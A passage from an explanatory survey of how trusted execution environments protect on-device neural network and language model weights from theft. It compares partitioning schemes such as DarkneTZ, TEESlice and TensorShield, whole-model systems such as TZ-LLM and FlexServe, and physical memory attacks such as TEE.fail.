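One way round these limits is to keep only the most sensitive layers in the TEE. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, ran a network's early layers on the ordinary processor and its last layers in TrustZone. Their main goal was to stop membership inference, and earlier research had found that the last layers retain the most information about individual training examples. Hiding only the output layer left their attacker doing no better than random guessing and lowered performance by 3%. Filling all the available secure memory with layers lowered performance by up to 10%.

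*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested DarkneTZ and four other partition schemes against a thief who works out the network's structure and downloads a public pretrained model with the same structure. The thief copies into it the weights that the scheme leaves outside the TEE, then trains the result on the protected model's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the training set.

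The main experiment covered three image networks and four data sets. The table shows the results for one of the twelve combinations, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The last column shows how much the thief closed the gap between the black-box floor and the white-box ceiling.

| Scheme | What the TEE holds | Accuracy of the thief's copy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.63% | 100% |
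| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.28% | 96% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers; masks the rest | 78.51% | 95% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.01% | 95% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the ReLU layers | 74.84% | 90% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.11% | 83% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.41% | 0% |

Over all twelve combinations, the stolen copies were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made by a black-box thief. Those multiples probably exaggerate the damage. On CIFAR-10, the black-box copies scored only 15% to 24%, when guessing would have scored 10%, and a thief who fine-tuned a good public model more skilfully could probably do better. That would shrink the multiples, but the stolen copies would still be nearly as good as the originals.

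DarkneTZ also did worse at its original purpose than its designers had found. With the last layer of ResNet18 hidden, an attacker could still judge correctly in 81.10% of cases whether a CIFAR-100 picture had been in the training set, compared with 82.75% without any protection. Hiding the real output layer did little to stop the attack because it built a surrogate from the exposed layers and looked for traces of the training pictures there.

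Putting more layers into the TEE helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how many are needed. To reduce theft to the black-box level by shielding AlexNet's last layers, an owner would have to run 39% of the computation in the TEE for one data set and all of it for another. The average was 82%, which leaves little reason to split the network.

### TEESlice separates the secrets before training

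Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training a network on private data before dividing it. The training changes every weight, including those that end up outside the isolated hardware. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the network before training it on private data.

The model's owner starts with a public network, the *backbone*, and leaves its weights unchanged. Small private layers, called slices, connect nearby layers of the backbone, and only the slices learn from the private data. Training also adjusts a number that scales each slice's output. The owner then repeatedly deletes the slices with the smallest numbers and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The remaining slices run in the TEE, along with light operations such as ReLU. The graphics chip does the backbone's multiplications, which use weights anyone can download.

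The TEE masks the inputs it sends to the graphics chip, much as ShadowNet does, and can also check the chip's work cheaply. Suppose the chip should multiply the input [1, 1] by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and returns [4, 6]. The TEE has chosen secret numbers in advance, say [1, 2], and stored $W$ times those numbers, which is [5, 11]. Now it compares two short sums: 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16 from the chip's answer, and 1 × 5 + 1 × 11 = 16 from the input. If an attacker had changed the answer to [4, 7], the first sum would be 18.

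Against TEESlice, the attacker's copy of ResNet18 scored 10.90% on CIFAR-100, below the black-box figure. On CIFAR-10 it scored 31.40%, compared with 19.88% for the black box and 95.91% for the unprotected model, so TEESlice fell slightly short of black-box protection there. When the attacker could make up to 30,000 queries, the results for TEESlice and a fully shielded model did not differ significantly. The TEE did about 5% of the computation on average.

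TEESlice lowers accuracy in some cases (ResNet18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100) and makes the model much slower. On a desktop PC with Intel's SGX, a protected ResNet18 classified 64 CIFAR-10 images per second, compared with 289 with no protection and 8 with the whole model inside the TEE. The owner also has to retrain the model around a public design, so TEESlice suits someone whose weights are valuable but whose model structure isn't secret.

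### TensorShield looks for the weights that matter

Sun and colleagues keep the usual order, training first and dividing afterwards, but choose what to hide more carefully. They score each *tensor*, meaning one array of weights within a layer:

$$I=\left(\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right)\times\big(1-\cos(f_{\text{private}},f_{\text{public}})\big)$$

The first factor estimates how much recent changes $\Delta w_i$ to the tensor's $n$ weights have helped reduce the training loss $L$. In the second factor, $f$ is a heat map showing which parts of an image the network relies on. If the private model's map matches the public model's, the cosine is close to 1 and the score is close to zero, because a thief can download an equivalent tensor. A tensor with a first factor of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.98 scores 0.01, while a tensor with a first factor of 0.2 and a cosine of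 0.4 scores 0.12 and is more worth hiding.

With TensorShield, the owner hides the highest-scoring tensors in the trusted execution environment (TEE) until a simulated thief does at most one percentage point better than against a fully shielded model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8% of the weights was enough. Hiding the last four layers was not enough, even though they held more than 85% of the weights, because the critical tensors were spread through the network. TensorShield ran 4.3 times as fast on average as running the whole model in the TEE.

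TensorShield's reliance on a simulated attacker is also its weak point. It leaves some weights changed by private data outside the isolated hardware, and its evidence that exposing them is harmless comes from one kind of attack with few queries. It may also mask a critical tensor and send it to the GPU when that is faster, which calls for caution given the published attacks on masked weights.

*AegisGuard* applies a similar idea to the add-on weights (adapters) of fine-tuned language models, shielding only the sensitive adapters and pruning them. Wang and colleagues report that stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the whole model was shielded, and that AegisGuard used a quarter of the TEE memory that earlier partition schemes used.

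### The whole model inside

Running the whole model in the TEE avoids having to decide which weights are safe to expose. *TZ-LLM* does this for language models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory and a Rockchip RK3588 chip, whose NPU can do 6 trillion operations a second. The four test models had 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, and took up 1.0 to 7.9 GB.

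The system borrows memory from the ordinary operating system when a request arrives and returns it later. A network always uses its layers in the same order, so while the NPU computes one layer, the processor can decrypt the next and the storage chip can deliver the one after that. Some early layers can stay in secure memory between requests so the next answer starts sooner.

The developers split the NPU driver in two. The ordinary operating system still handles scheduling and power, while about 1,000 lines of driver code in the TEE start the secret jobs. Before each secret job, this code blocks the rest of the system from using the NPU and waits for any earlier job to finish.

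On three collections of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took on average 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected version that also had to load its weights from storage, and it generated the remaining tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with a model already loaded in memory, TZ-LLM slowed the first token by a factor of 2.5 to 3.7 on short chat prompts, but by 8% to 21% on the longer prompts in the other two collections.

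Isolated hardware protects the parameters better than the structure. The ordinary operating system sees how much memory each tensor needs and how long each NPU job takes, and *TZ-LLM* acknowledges that this may reveal the model's design. Loading dummy weights and running dummy jobs could hide the design but would add further delay.

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, can protect scattered pages of memory, so it avoids the search for a contiguous block. A small monitor beneath the operating system controls address translation and protects a page by deleting its entry from the operating system's translation table. The operating system can still request the page back, but can't read it until the TEE has wiped it. Using scattered pages reduces the time to set aside 8 GB from 6.44 seconds to 0.57.

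FlexServe ran models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a NanoPC-T6, another 16 GB board with an NPU that performs 6 trillion operations per second. It produced the first token ten times as fast as a simple TrustZone design that used only the main processor, and 2.4 times as fast as one that used an NPU and overlapped steps. It generated text 0.6% to 6.3% more slowly than unprotected inference, a difference users would notice more. Other apps kept 97.2% of their speed.

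*TZ-LLM* had rejected this kind of memory protection because the extra address translation slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and by nearly 10% in the worst case. *FlexServe* reports a similar average slowdown, 2.5%, but its monitor switches the translation off when no protected model is in use.

In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the model in a protected virtual machine, a second system that a hypervisor isolates from the main one. They gave the virtual machine direct access to the on-chip accelerator, removed unneeded software, and grouped operations so that it has to communicate with anything outside it less often. Their prototype ran on the RK3588S, a chip closely related to the one in the other two boards, and used the manufacturer's accelerator software. Wu and colleagues object that a virtual machine needs its own operating system, which takes up memory that is scarce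 on a phone.

### When the attacker owns the hardware

In their slides, Moon and colleagues say they want to stop malicious device owners. FlexServe is instead designed to stop someone who breaks into an operating system that was uncompromised when the device started. That doesn't cover a device owner who installs their own operating system from the outset, and FlexServe takes its NPU driver from that system. To guard against this, the model's owner would have to withhold the key from phones on which the user has unlocked the start-up checks.

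*FlexServe* and *TZ-LLM* both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. *TZ-LLM* explains that TrustZone does not encrypt memory. TrustZone stops other software from reading the weights, but they are stored unencrypted in the memory chips. An attacker could read them with a cold-boot attack, for example, by cutting the power and reading the chips before their contents fade.

Server processors do encrypt the memory of their TEEs, but in autumn 2025 academic researchers showed that this isn't enough either. They placed a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a server's memory module and its socket.

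| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from Intel's SGX; a way to tamper with AMD's protected virtual machines despite attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key with which an SGX server signs its attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from newer Intel servers; signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

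WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer who has seen the encrypted form of a known value can recognise it later. Battering RAM redirects addresses so that the processor reads or writes encrypted data in the wrong place. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. That is a reasonable answer for a locked, guarded data centre, but a man-at-the-end attacker already has physical access to the machine.

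Some attacks on encrypted memory need no interposer. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) cites two, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, which use patterns in the encrypted data to steal a shielded network's weights and its users' inputs.

The equipment for the server attacks would not fit most phones. Server memory sits in sockets, while a phone's memory is usually soldered on top of the processor or beside it, so an attacker would need skill at removing and reattaching tiny chips. If the phone doesn't encrypt its secure memory, an attacker who reached the connection between memory and processor could read the weights directly, without the methods used against repetitive encryption.

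The danger to attestation applies more fully to phones. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can write a program that imitates a TEE, passes the model owner's check and receives the model's key on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer can revoke the attestation key once it learns of the theft, but the attacker keeps any weights already taken. The attack needs to succeed on only one phone, because all users usually have the same model.

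### Accelerators with built-in protection

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, Hopper and Blackwell, have a confidential computing mode that extends protection to the graphics processor, so a server can isolate a model without giving up the processor's speed. The mode still relies on attestation, and TEE.fail used its stolen keys to pass off unprotected Nvidia workloads as protected ones.

For smaller devices, most of this is still research. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) presented an accelerator that encrypts the data it stores in external memory and keeps that data confidential even if an attacker controls the processor that sends it commands. Because neural networks use memory in a predictable pattern, the encryption could be simpler, and a prototype on a reprogrammable chip ran only about 3% slower. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the subject of *An Early Experience*,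 would let ordinary developers create isolated compartments with encrypted memory, but *TZ-LLM* noted in 2025 that phones did not yet have the hardware for it.

### How many phone models use a TEE

There is no reliable count of deployed models that run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the number is probably very small. A model that runs in a TEE has to be encrypted in storage, since otherwise a thief could copy the file. About 1.5% of the models in the THEMIS study were encrypted, so at most that share ran in a TEE, and most of the encrypted models probably relied on ordinary encryption without one. That sample covers models inside Android apps, not those that manufacturers build into the operating system, where a TEE would be easier to use.

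App developers can't easily change this themselves. The device maker must sign FlexServe's inference program, for instance, before the TEE will load it, and the prototype relied on a community project's reverse engineering of the NPU because the manufacturer's software was closed. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that phones still lacked widely adopted software for running models in a TEE. Developers would need such software to support many model formats and several manufacturers' processors.
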